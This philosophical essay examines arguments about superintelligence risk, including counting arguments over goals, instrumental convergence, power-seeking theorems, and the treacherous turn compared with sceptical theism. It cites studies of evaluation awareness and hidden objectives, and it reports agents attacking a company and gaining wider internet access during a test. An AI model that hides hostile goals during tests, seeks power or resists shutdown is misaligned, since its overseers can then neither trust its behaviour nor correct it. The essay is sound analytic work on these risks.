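Even if Barta's argument succeeded, it would rule out only a machine with the greatest possible power, knowledge and goodness. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require the greatest possible capability, and people may not need a superintelligence to be perfectly good.

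Perfect goodness may be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that if God could always have made a better world than the one he made, he could always have acted better, so nobody could be perfectly good. One reply is that a choice can be beyond criticism even if its result could have been better. If there is no best option, insisting on the best would prevent God from choosing anything, so he has a good reason not to insist on it. A machine with limited resources might not face an endless series of better options, but it too can choose well without producing the best possible result.

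Mawson distinguishes doing one's duty from doing the best one can for people. If he gives his pupils all the tutorials he owes them and then goes to the pub, he could have done more for them, but he has done nothing wrong. A machine that never harmed anyone without good reason, and otherwise helped only moderately, would be safe in a way that a machine devoted to the greatest good might not be. Häggström, for example, imagines a utilitarian machine that turns human brains into something more pleasurable.

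If safety requires a goodness score of only 5, then A, B and C are all safe, and the conflict between capability and goodness does no harm. If it requires 8, only B is safe, and choosing it means giving up two points of capability.

However, the goodness score that safety requires may rise with capability. A machine that cared about people's comfort but not their freedom might be a useful adviser but a terrible ruler. Suppose a machine is safe exactly when its goodness is at least equal to its capability. Then B and C are safe, but A and D are not, even though D is as capable as A and as good as B. Even without a trade-off between capability and goodness, the best available machine might be unsafe, because the highest goodness score anyone can achieve might be too low for a machine that powerful.

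## What would most superintelligences want or do?

Even if a good superintelligence is possible, it might be rare. Some people who expect disaster argue that nearly all possible goals would be bad for humans. Others argue that nearly all agents would seek power, whatever their goals. Both are claims about most superintelligences, and neither has a definite meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each possible goal.

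### The need for a measure

"Most goals" has a meaning only relative to a measure over goals, a rule that assigns weights to sets of possible goals so that the total weight is 1. We can find out whether most of the socks in a drawer are black by counting them, but counting can't show which kind of goal is more common, because there are infinitely many goals of each kind. For example, a machine could want to protect humans and own exactly one paperclip, or exactly two, and so on forever, and the same goes for machines that want to kill humans.

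The principle of indifference, the obvious rule for weighing possibilities, gives them equal weight when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, even if what we know about the machine stays the same. Suppose we know only that a superintelligence has some final goal. Either the goal spares humans or it does not, so each possibility gets a weight of 1/2. Now list ten goals the machine might have, such as making paperclips, counting grains of sand and calculating digits of pi, and suppose that exactly one of the ten spares humans. That goal gets a weight of 1/10. If we then split it into nine more specific versions, the list has 18 goals, nine of which spare humans, and their combined weight is 1/2.

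Using a continuous scale doesn't help. Suppose a machine will leave humans a square piece of land with sides of up to 10 km. If every side length is equally likely, the chance that the sides are shorter than 5 km is 1/2. If every area up to 100 km² is equally likely, the chance is 1/4, because a square with 5 km sides has an area of 25 km². To choose between these answers, we need to know something about how the machine gets its goal.

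### Counting bad goals

The counting argument for bad goals starts from the observation that very few possible goals have anything to do with human welfare. Suppose a future worth living in needs 20 things, such as freedom, friendship and variety, and half of all possible goals would preserve any given one of them. If the 20 are independent, only about one goal in a million would preserve them all. According to the argument, a superintelligence will use humans as raw material unless its builders can give it one of these rare goals.

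*Counting Arguments and AI* quotes several passages that seem to rely on such reasoning. In one, a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. In another, the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges, who wrote the paper, compares this reasoning with a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists calculate the odds against a working protein coming together by chance, and conclude that evolution couldn't have produced it. But evolution makes small changes to proteins that already work. For example, the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar.

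Developers don't draw minds at random either. A neural network with random settings produces nothing useful until developers train it, mostly on things that humans wrote or recorded. The relevant probabilities are therefore the ones that training produces, and they can be far from equal. If only one of 1,000 possible goals is good, but training makes it 5,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance of getting it is about 83%.

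A defender of the counting argument can reply that training selects goals only through the behaviour they produce, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose 100 goals would all have earned the machine full marks, but only ten of them would lead it to spare humans in situations that didn't come up in training. Then a machine that passed may still have a bad goal. This argument is better because it counts only the goals that survive training, but it still needs a probability for each of them. Training may favour some of the 100, perhaps because they are simpler or closer to what the machine has already learnt, so it doesn't follow that the chance of a good goal is 10%. Different training also gives different probabilities, so no count can justify the words "no matter how it was trained".

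Gyges accepts that careless AI developers could cause a disaster, but thinks that people who are sure of doom have no real reason for it apart from the counting argument. This is unfair to them, because Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses two other reasons, both with some experimental support. The first is that engineers sometimes reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. The second is that agents sometimes learn the wrong goal from the right rewards. One that had learnt to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

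Thorstad accepts that some such errors will occur and escape detection, but he doubts that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, for moral reasons. This answer shows that the model could tell what people would object to, but not what a machine with the power to give everyone tumours would do. Thorstad's better point is that broad training leaves less room for crude mistakes, because the machine meets more of the situations in which a wrong goal would show.

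Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also asks how large the errors would be. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, since a future without one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might consist of the same perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a drawing of a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. If machines learn values in this way, the 20 things that a good future needs aren't independent, and the figure of one in a million is wrong. Humans' values also differ, so a machine's values could differ a little from any one person's and be no worse than another person's. But Grace allows that training might accidentally produce a machine that only pretends to have the values its developers want, and its real values could then be almost anything.

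### Goals that reward intelligence

Competition between machines could also change how likely each goal is. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a machine kind. But a paperclip maximiser has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wants intelligence for its own sake avoids these difficulties, so the essay expects goals that reward becoming more intelligent to win in the long run.

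Even a small disadvantage could matter. If two kinds of machine start out equally common and one multiplies 1% faster in each round of competition, it will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 rounds.

It is hard to show that there is such a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser also has a reason to become more intelligent, because that will help it make paperclips. A machine that values intelligence for its own sake might even fall behind if it kept thinking while its rival built factories. One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might likewise beat sophisticated ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the world, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

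The essay treats lock-in as the best objection. A machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once, if it then eliminated all its competitors. The essay replies that keeping control forever would take a great deal of intelligence. That is probably true, but the machine could value that intelligence only as a means to its goal, and a machine with no rivals can survive being 1% less efficient. So the argument applies more to a long contest between many machines than to a first superintelligence that prevents the contest. It also gives humans little reassurance, since a machine devoted to becoming more intelligent might want the whole Earth for its computers.

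### Convergent means

People may be able to predict what an agent will do to achieve its final goals without knowing what those goals are. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. For instance, a robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that a system would have them unless somebody specifically counteracted them.

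Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain things would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list consists of survival, better thinking, better technology, more resources and keeping the same final goals, though *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires the last of these. Agents that pursue the same resources could come into conflict even if their final goals were compatible. Grace imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they may fight over it.

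Bostrom moves quickly from what would help an agent to what it will pursue. Gallow separates the claim that resources would be *valuable* to a superintelligence from the claim that pursuing them would be *rational*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and might well fail. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk.

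Some answer that a superintelligence could get resources at a much lower cost than humans can. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about Sia's desires. That seems too strict, because a cleverer machine that can build a power station in a tenth of the time usually gives up less of whatever else it could have done. But even a low cost is a reason to hold back if there is no benefit, as in the milk case.

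Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that agents are likely to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity, not just that many agents would seek some power. Thorstad calls the stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that its leading defences fail.

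It also isn't obvious what it means for something to help with a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On probabilistic accounts, an act promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, but whether it does so depends on what the act is compared with. Buying a lottery ticket makes someone more likely to get rich than doing nothing does, but perhaps less likely than starting a company does. Other accounts use fit, which is roughly how closely the act brings the world into line with the goal. Sharadin grants for the sake of argument that intelligent agents could have any goals, but argues that neither kind of account supports a dangerous form of convergence.

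### The power-seeking theorem

Examples about coffee and milk can't settle what most agents would do, because they can't cover every goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a proof instead in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and rules about which states each action leads to. Each state has a reward, and an optimal agent acts to get the greatest total reward over time.

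Suppose an agent can take one action that leads to a single end state A, in which it is switched off, or another that leads to a choice of three end states, B, C and D. It will stay forever in the end state it reaches, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. We don't know the four rewards, but each is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The second action is best unless A has the highest reward, so it is best 3/4 of the time. With 999 end states to choose from instead of three, it would be best 99.9% of the time.

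This agent usually avoids A only because there are more chances of a high reward elsewhere, not because it fears being off. A completely short-sighted agent would instead compare A only with the next state on the other path, the junction where it chooses between B, C and D, and would be equally likely to prefer either.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

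Here R(s) is the reward in s, and V*(s, γ) is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. E is the average over the rewards the states might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

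The theorem doesn't require independent rewards. An agent that gets a reward of 10 at A and rewards of 1, 2 and 3 at B, C and D should go to A. But there are 24 ways to distribute these four numbers among the four states, and A gets the 10 in only six of them. When Turner and colleagues prove a claim about "most" reward functions, they mean that for any initial assignment of rewards, at least half of its rearrangements favour the action that keeps more options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that in a small example, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding the "off" state. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

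These results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent is optimal, so it never makes a mistake.
- It has a single reward function, which depends only on the state it is in, and it adds up its rewards over time.
- There are finitely many states, and somebody has already decided which outcomes count as one state and which as several.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts as much as the original.
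- In the version with end states, the agent cares about the long run.

Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI might plausibly seek power on a large scale, and they leave it to later work to extend the theory from optimal agents to trained ones. They also note that their measure of power depends on which rewards are likely. For example, if it were certain that the agent would be rewarded only for being off, the "off" state would have the most power.

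### Counting sheep

Dividing outcomes into states raises the same problem as dividing goals into two kinds or ten. Thorstad shows this by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a set of many states in which the machine does harmless things such as counting sheep. The machine can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and the alternative is still a choice of B, C and D. The best of the 100 states is then in Dreamland 97% of the time. If the theorem predicts that real machines will resist shutdown, it should also predict that they will choose Dreamland, and that developers could remove the danger by telling their machines about it.

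A sophisticated agent would presumably see that all ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he thinks it gives up counting states, the method that made shutdown look unattractive. A defender of the theorem could count only outcomes that a plausible goal would distinguish. Few goals distinguish between one imaginary sheep and the next, but many distinguish between the things an active machine could do with a planet. This repair is sensible, but it relies on a view about which goals are plausible that the theorem doesn't supply.

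Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes most rearrangements favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. A machine's training may likewise make some rearrangements far more likely than others.

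A machine that resists shutdown wouldn't necessarily disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and an agent can use power, as they define it, to save whales, for example. Thorstad agrees that resistance to shutdown matters if a machine is already trying to take over, but he objects that the theorem doesn't show that a machine would try.

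### Agents with random desires

Gallow concedes more to Bostrom about the measure by assuming that Sia's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, although he thinks it reasonable to expect that training a machine for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. He then asks what she would choose if she were perfectly rational. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so he puts a probability distribution over desires and looks for biases. He calls Sia biased towards an act if she is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked at random. With three acts available, a 34% chance of choosing one of them is a bias, even though she will probably choose another.

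Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires, towards acts that leave less to chance, and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He concedes that the biases he found may be a reason to worry if it is right to treat a superintelligence's desires as random, but he concludes that they support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

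Gallow's measure treats the value Sia puts on one possible world as independent of the value she puts on any other. In most goals that people discuss, these values are related. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably like one with 1,001 slightly more, which is why resources are useful to it. A measure that gave more weight to goals of this kind might well produce a bias towards resources. Gallow's result therefore shows that "random desires" are not enough to predict that real machines would seek resources, but it doesn't rule out that they would.

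In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the idea of convergence. He considers an agent with random desires. It can have any desires except complete indifference, and any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values rearranged among those outcomes. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. He proves that if one act leaves open everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first act. For example, a random agent is more likely than not to choose survival, provided that it can get whatever would have followed its death by staying alive and doing nothing.

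Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and then there may be no answer to which choice most agents would make. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Plan 1 lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Plan 2 lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and gives each of the others 1/12. An easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, expects 1 from Plan 1 and 11/12 from Plan 2. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/9 from Plan 1 and 1/4 from Plan 2. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which plan most agents would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could avoid this problem.

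The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent that maximises expected utility could prefer another position, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Convergence is therefore most informative about a machine with a good chance of overwhelming everyone else, and much less informative about one among many strong rivals. Tarsney concedes that he hasn't shown that real machines will have anything like random goals, and notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if some friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings.

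### From power to extinction

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that an agent may need some power without always having reason to seek more, as a father needs some money and influence to look after his children. Svarc argues that convergence threatens human survival only if, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is a machine's best way to achieve all its goals taken together, even if this destroys humanity. Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply this, because a machine might also want to avoid violence or defer to humans. Svarc admits that any claim about what such machines would want is speculative, including his own suggestions.

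Svarc was criticising an earlier paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who reply that they are sympathetic to his general point. They say they meant only that convergence makes success at aligning powerful AI somewhat less likely, not that it proves humanity would be destroyed. Svarc had compared AIs with nations, which often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nations deter each other because they are similarly strong, whereas humans might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful machine.

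They also suggest that convergence would be more dangerous if humans treated AIs badly, by constantly destroying and replacing them, taking the products of their work and frustrating their goals. They therefore estimate the risk from three probabilities: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely humans are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If these were 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, the risk by this route would be 3%. This argument is more modest than the one Svarc attacks, and his objection doesn't refute it. But each probability needs its own evidence, and the instrumental convergence thesis bears directly only on the first.

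### Weakly goal-directed machines

All of these agents, from Turner's to Tarsney's, choose the best way they can find to get what they want. Grace thinks that real machines may be much less single-minded. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 20 °C, but it doesn't try to buy a better boiler or raise money for one. A household robot might follow a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so or tending to become more like an ideal maximiser.

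Buyers may prefer machines that are only weakly goal-directed. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are as dangerous as people fear, they will also cause smaller problems, which gives users a reason to avoid them. But she recognises that people also have an incentive to use machines that make their own plans, because these save them work. Since she wrote in 2022, developers have worked hard on systems that carry out long tasks on their own. This makes the economy she pictured, with few agents, look less likely, but a machine can act on its own for days without being a maximiser. Weak goal-directedness doesn't guarantee safety either, since Grace thinks that humans, who are imperfect maximisers, are already close enough to perfect ones to be alarming.

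There is now some evidence from real systems. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated how OpenAI agents had come to attack the company Hugging Face during a test. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, said the agents did many things, such as getting better internet access, because these might be generally useful and not because of a specific plan to cheat. One case can show that a kind of behaviour is possible, but it doesn't establish how common that behaviour would be among all the machines people might build. Although hundreds of agents took part, they came from one developer, faced the same test and communicated with each other, so they don't count as hundreds of independent observations. Even a large, varied sample would show only how likely current training methods are to produce different goals, and a superintelligence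 might come from other methods.

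## Can good behaviour show that a cleverer agent has good goals?

If nobody can predict what a superintelligence will want, people could build one, test it somewhere safe and judge its goals by its behaviour, much as they judge each other's characters. But an agent that behaves well in front of witnesses may have good goals or may only be pretending to have them, and a very clever agent would presumably be better at pretending. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a similar inference, from how the world looks to what its maker wants. Danaher uses their debate to ask what tests could show about a superintelligence.

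### Rowe's fawn

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a forest fire that traps a fawn. It suffers terrible burns and lies in agony for several days before it dies. His argument against God's existence starts from cases like this. Slightly shortened from the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, it runs:

1. There is intense suffering that an omnipotent, omniscient being could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something at least as bad.
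2. An omniscient, wholly good being would prevent any suffering of this kind.
3. So there is no omnipotent, omniscient, wholly good being.

Unlike Mackie, Rowe claimed only that suffering makes God's existence less probable, because the first premise is probably true. No good that we know of would justify God in letting the fawn suffer, and Rowe inferred that probably no good at all would. He counted as known every good people can conceive of, including eternal bliss after death. He admitted that the fawn's suffering might still serve some good in a way nobody has noticed.

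### Goods out of sight

Sceptical theists reject Rowe's inference. They say that God could have reasons beyond human understanding, so our failure to find a reason for the fawn's suffering is no evidence that there isn't one. Stephen Wykstra called Rowe's reasoning a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect too small to see.

Perrine's *Skeptical Theism* describes a doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and announces that it is free of bacteria. The doctor is unreasonable, because a contaminated needle would look the same. Wykstra's principle is roughly that people can infer a claim from how things seem only if it is reasonable to think that things would probably seem different if the claim were false. He argued that Rowe's inference fails this test because our abilities compared with God's are like an infant's compared with its parents', and an infant can't evaluate its parents' plans.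 Similarly, a chess novice may know that a grandmaster wants to win but not see how her last move helps.

In Michael Bergmann's version, we have no good reason to believe that the goods we know of are a representative sample of all the goods there are. A gardener who has grown many varieties of hot pepper, and never seen one flower in early spring, can reasonably conclude that none of them do, but a gardener who has grown only habaneros cannot. Bergmann doesn't claim that the goods we know of are unrepresentative, and he thinks an atheist could agree with him.

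### Danaher's analogy

Some critics of Bostrom's argument for disaster suggest that developers could keep a new AI in a controlled environment, test it repeatedly, and release it only when it had behaved well for long enough. Like Rowe, these critics infer how things probably are from how they seem. Bostrom replies with the treacherous turn, the hypothesis that an agent with hostile goals would behave well until it no longer needed to. If that is true, friendly and hostile agents would behave alike during the tests, just as clean and contaminated needles look alike.

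Danaher sees the same moves in both debates. Someone believes in a very powerful and intelligent agent, or in the danger of one. A critic objects on the basis of appearances. The believer replies that this agent's mind is so far beyond ours that we can't trust appearances.

Danaher also lists some differences. The familiar one is that only God would be maximally powerful and intelligent. God is also supposed to have created everything, so everything is evidence about him, which isn't true of a machine. Sceptical theists reject an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom rejects one from apparent goodness. Theism also affects nearly everything a believer thinks about the world, whereas doubts about a superintelligence affect only how people understand and deal with AI. He thinks the similarity holds despite these differences.

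More importantly for the strength of Bostrom's reply, a machine that takes a treacherous turn has to mislead people on purpose, whereas the God of the sceptical theists need not be hiding anything, since his reasons may be too hard for us to grasp. This makes Bostrom's hypothesis less mysterious, because spies and con men do the same thing for reasons that everyone understands. It also makes the hypothesis more demanding, because the machine must have a hostile goal, understand its situation, see the advantage of waiting and make no revealing mistakes.

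### The walker in the woods

Critics say that sceptical theists' answer to Rowe creates serious problems. *Sceptical theism* (McBrayer, 2015) lists several charges, including that the view leads to a much wider scepticism and to moral paralysis.

To explain the second charge, Danaher imagines a walker in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Most people would untie the child and call an ambulance. But if the walker is a theist, she believes God would allow this suffering only for a good reason. If she is also a sceptical theist, she thinks her failure to see a reason is no evidence that there isn't one. For all she knows, saving the child would prevent some greater good. The philosopher Scott Sehon concludes that such a person "should have no confidence in her moral judgments".

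Some sceptical theists answer that God has commanded people to help each other, so the walker knows what to do. But if God can have reasons that we can't understand, he might have such a reason to deceive us about his commands. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg has argued that sceptical theists cannot tell whether God is lying to them.

A better answer is that the greater good may depend on God leaving people free to act, not on the suffering itself. A mother who lets her son skip his homework wants him to become responsible, not to get a bad mark, and he can become responsible by deciding to finish the work. If God allows suffering for a similar reason, the walker prevents nothing good by saving the child. This answer helps with the child but not with Rowe's fawn, because nobody had a chance to rescue it.

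Daniel Howard-Snyder replies that sceptical theism doesn't cause the paralysis. If the right act is always the one with the best consequences, atheists don't know what to do either, because nobody knows all the consequences of an act. If our duties depend on facts we can usually discover, such as that a child is bleeding, sceptical theists can discover those facts too. He seems to be right about ordinary ignorance of consequences. But a theist, unlike an atheist, has a reason to think that someone wise has allowed the child's suffering for the best.

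### Suspicion of every machine

Critics of sceptical theism argue that the view is wrong because it would lead to paralysis. Danaher makes a similar argument, a *reductio ad absurdum*, against the treacherous turn. He says that we should abandon or revise an idea if it commits us to absurd beliefs, and that this one does. If a machine could hide its abilities as well as its goals, a dangerous machine might already exist. Writing in 2015, he asked whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be biding its time. He also compared Bostrom with Hume, who argued that we aren't entitled to infer that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it has risen every day so far. People understand Hume's argument but sensibly ignore it in everyday life.

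The comparison with Hume is unfair to Bostrom. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction from experience, and he gives no particular reason to expect a change. Bostrom gives one, which is that a hostile agent would gain by behaving well during tests and might gain by behaving badly later. If a shop's till has always held the right amount on days when the owner announced an inspection, someone can doubt that this proves the cashier honest without being a sceptic about induction.

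The hypothesis also doesn't require anyone to suspect Watson, because a program that can't make long-term plans can't plan to deceive people, and its makers may know from the way it works that it can't make such plans. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala made this objection to Danaher, who conceded in a summary of his paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that he had pushed the point too far. Danaher still thinks nobody knows how to recognise when a machine first becomes capable of such deception. That worry about future machines is reasonable rather than absurd, so it doesn't support the reductio.

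A related complaint is that no evidence could count against the hypothesis if bad behaviour shows that a machine is hostile and good behaviour shows that it is hiding something. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers no theory that data could falsify.

Perrine discusses the same problem for theism. Adding claims to a hypothesis just to protect it from evidence against it is bad practice, unless the hypothesis itself gives some reason to expect them to be true. The treacherous turn does well by this standard, because an agent with hostile goals and enough intelligence would have an obvious motive to hide them. This explains why a hostile agent might look friendly, but it is no reason to think that any particular friendly-looking agent is hostile.

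### More worried than Bostrom

Danaher's second argument, which he calls the *a fortiori* argument, opposes his first. If Bostrom is right to take such strange possibilities seriously, then we know only a tiny part of what a superintelligence might do. Danaher quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how anyone could understand a machine that is thinking "in dimensions you can't conceive of". Danaher concludes that we should then be far more worried than even Bostrom seems to be, and that we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing machine has already made the turn.

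He thinks the argument may be more persuasive about machines than about God, because believers can look for signs of God's intentions in the whole of creation, while testers see only how a machine behaves in an artificial environment. Some people want to continue the research because of its benefits. He replies that someone whose disease a machine has cured is better off, but that nobody could be sure the machine would be good for humanity in the long run.

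Taken that far, however, the scepticism no longer supports shutting anything down. If a machine's apparent benefits may lead to unforeseeable disasters, then its apparent harms may lead to unforeseeable benefits, and a ban on research may have unforeseeable consequences too. We would have no idea what to do. Bostrom's reply to his critics needs only the much more limited claim that good behaviour is weaker evidence of an agent's goals than bad behaviour, because a hostile agent has a motive to look friendly, whereas a friendly agent seldom has a motive to look hostile.

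Losing a source of reassurance doesn't make the danger greater. If a woman discovers that her smoke alarm has no battery, a fire is no more likely. She should worry more only if she had been relying on the alarm. Similarly, Bostrom's hypothesis of a treacherous turn should worry people who were relying on tests to catch a hostile machine. Bostrom wasn't relying on them, so the hypothesis gives him no reason to worry more.

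Danaher does not choose between the two arguments. He says the key question is what standard people should use when making claims about what is possible or probable for a superintelligence. Putting numbers on the tests makes that question easier to answer.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that the probability that an agent has hostile goals is 10% before anyone tests it, and that an agent with good goals passes the test 99% of the time. Let q be the probability that a hostile agent passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an agent is hostile, given that it has passed, is

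0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9 × 0.99).

The result depends on q:

| Hostile agent's pass rate (q) | Probability of hostile goals after a pass | Probability of hostile goals after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 53% |
| 50% | 5% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |

The third row's figures follow from a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 100 of them hostile. Fifty of the hostile agents and 891 of the 900 good agents pass, so 50 of the 941 that pass are hostile, or about 5%. The other 50 hostile agents and nine good agents fail, so 50 of the 59 that fail are hostile, or about 85%.

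In the first row, the treacherous turn works perfectly. Hostile agents pass exactly as often as good ones, so neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about an agent's goals. In general, the probability of hostile goals before a test is the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. If a failure would raise that probability, a pass must lower it. So nobody can consistently treat a failed test as a warning and a passed test as no evidence.

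A pass can still be much weaker evidence than a failure. When q is 90%, a pass lowers the probability of hostile goals by less than one percentage point, while a failure raises it above 50%. Such a test would be well worth running, but a pass would be a poor reason to feel safe.

A pass can be evidence of good goals even if we are unsure about q. If q is equally likely to be 50% or 99%, for example, a pass lowers the probability of hostile goals from 10% to about 8%. So our ignorance of how a superintelligence would reason doesn't show that tests are worthless. To reach that conclusion, the a fortiori argument also needs the premise that a hostile superintelligence would almost certainly pass. That may well be true of an agent far cleverer than its testers, but it is a claim about the agent's abilities, which our ignorance of its mind doesn't establish.

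Repeating a test may not help much. If every hostile agent had an independent 50% chance of failing each time, ten passes would lower the probability of hostile goals from 10% to about 0.01%. But if half of the hostile agents fail every time and the other half pass as often as good agents do, the first pass lowers the probability to about 5% and further passes don't lower it, because only the careful hostile agents are left. Perrine and Wykstra defend theism in a similar way. Apparently pointless suffering may count against a God who always explains himself, but once people have given up that idea, more examples don't count against a God who seldom does. Testers who want to learn more need a different kind of test, preferably one that careful agents don't know how to pass.

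### Measuring the pass rate

One way to study how often a machine with bad goals passes a test is to deliberately train models to have hidden objectives and see whether the test reveals them. Researchers call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. If 70 out of 100 models with hidden objectives pass, q is about 70% for models like those. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions earlier work of this kind on deceptive behaviour that persists through safety training. However, a planted objective may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises by accident.

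Researchers have also measured whether models can detect that they are being tested, an ability that would help a model behave well only in tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls this evaluation awareness, and distinguishes it from a model's tendency to consider whether it is in a test and act on the answer. A model that can detect a test won't necessarily behave better because of it.

Models' ability to recognise tests seems to be growing. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only unprompted remarks would have made the newer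 model seem less aware of being tested. *EvalDetectBench* accordingly treats what models say about being tested as a lower bound on what they recognise.

Researchers can also look inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training a simple classifier on the internal states of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts that came from ordinary use. In all six models, given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that the models believed they were in a test, since the two sets of prompts may also have differed in style.

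There is better evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. So a model's behaviour when it thinks it is being tested may be a poor guide to its behaviour otherwise. However, even a model that never recognised a test could defeat one by a treacherous turn, because it could behave well in every situation until it was strong enough to stop behaving well.

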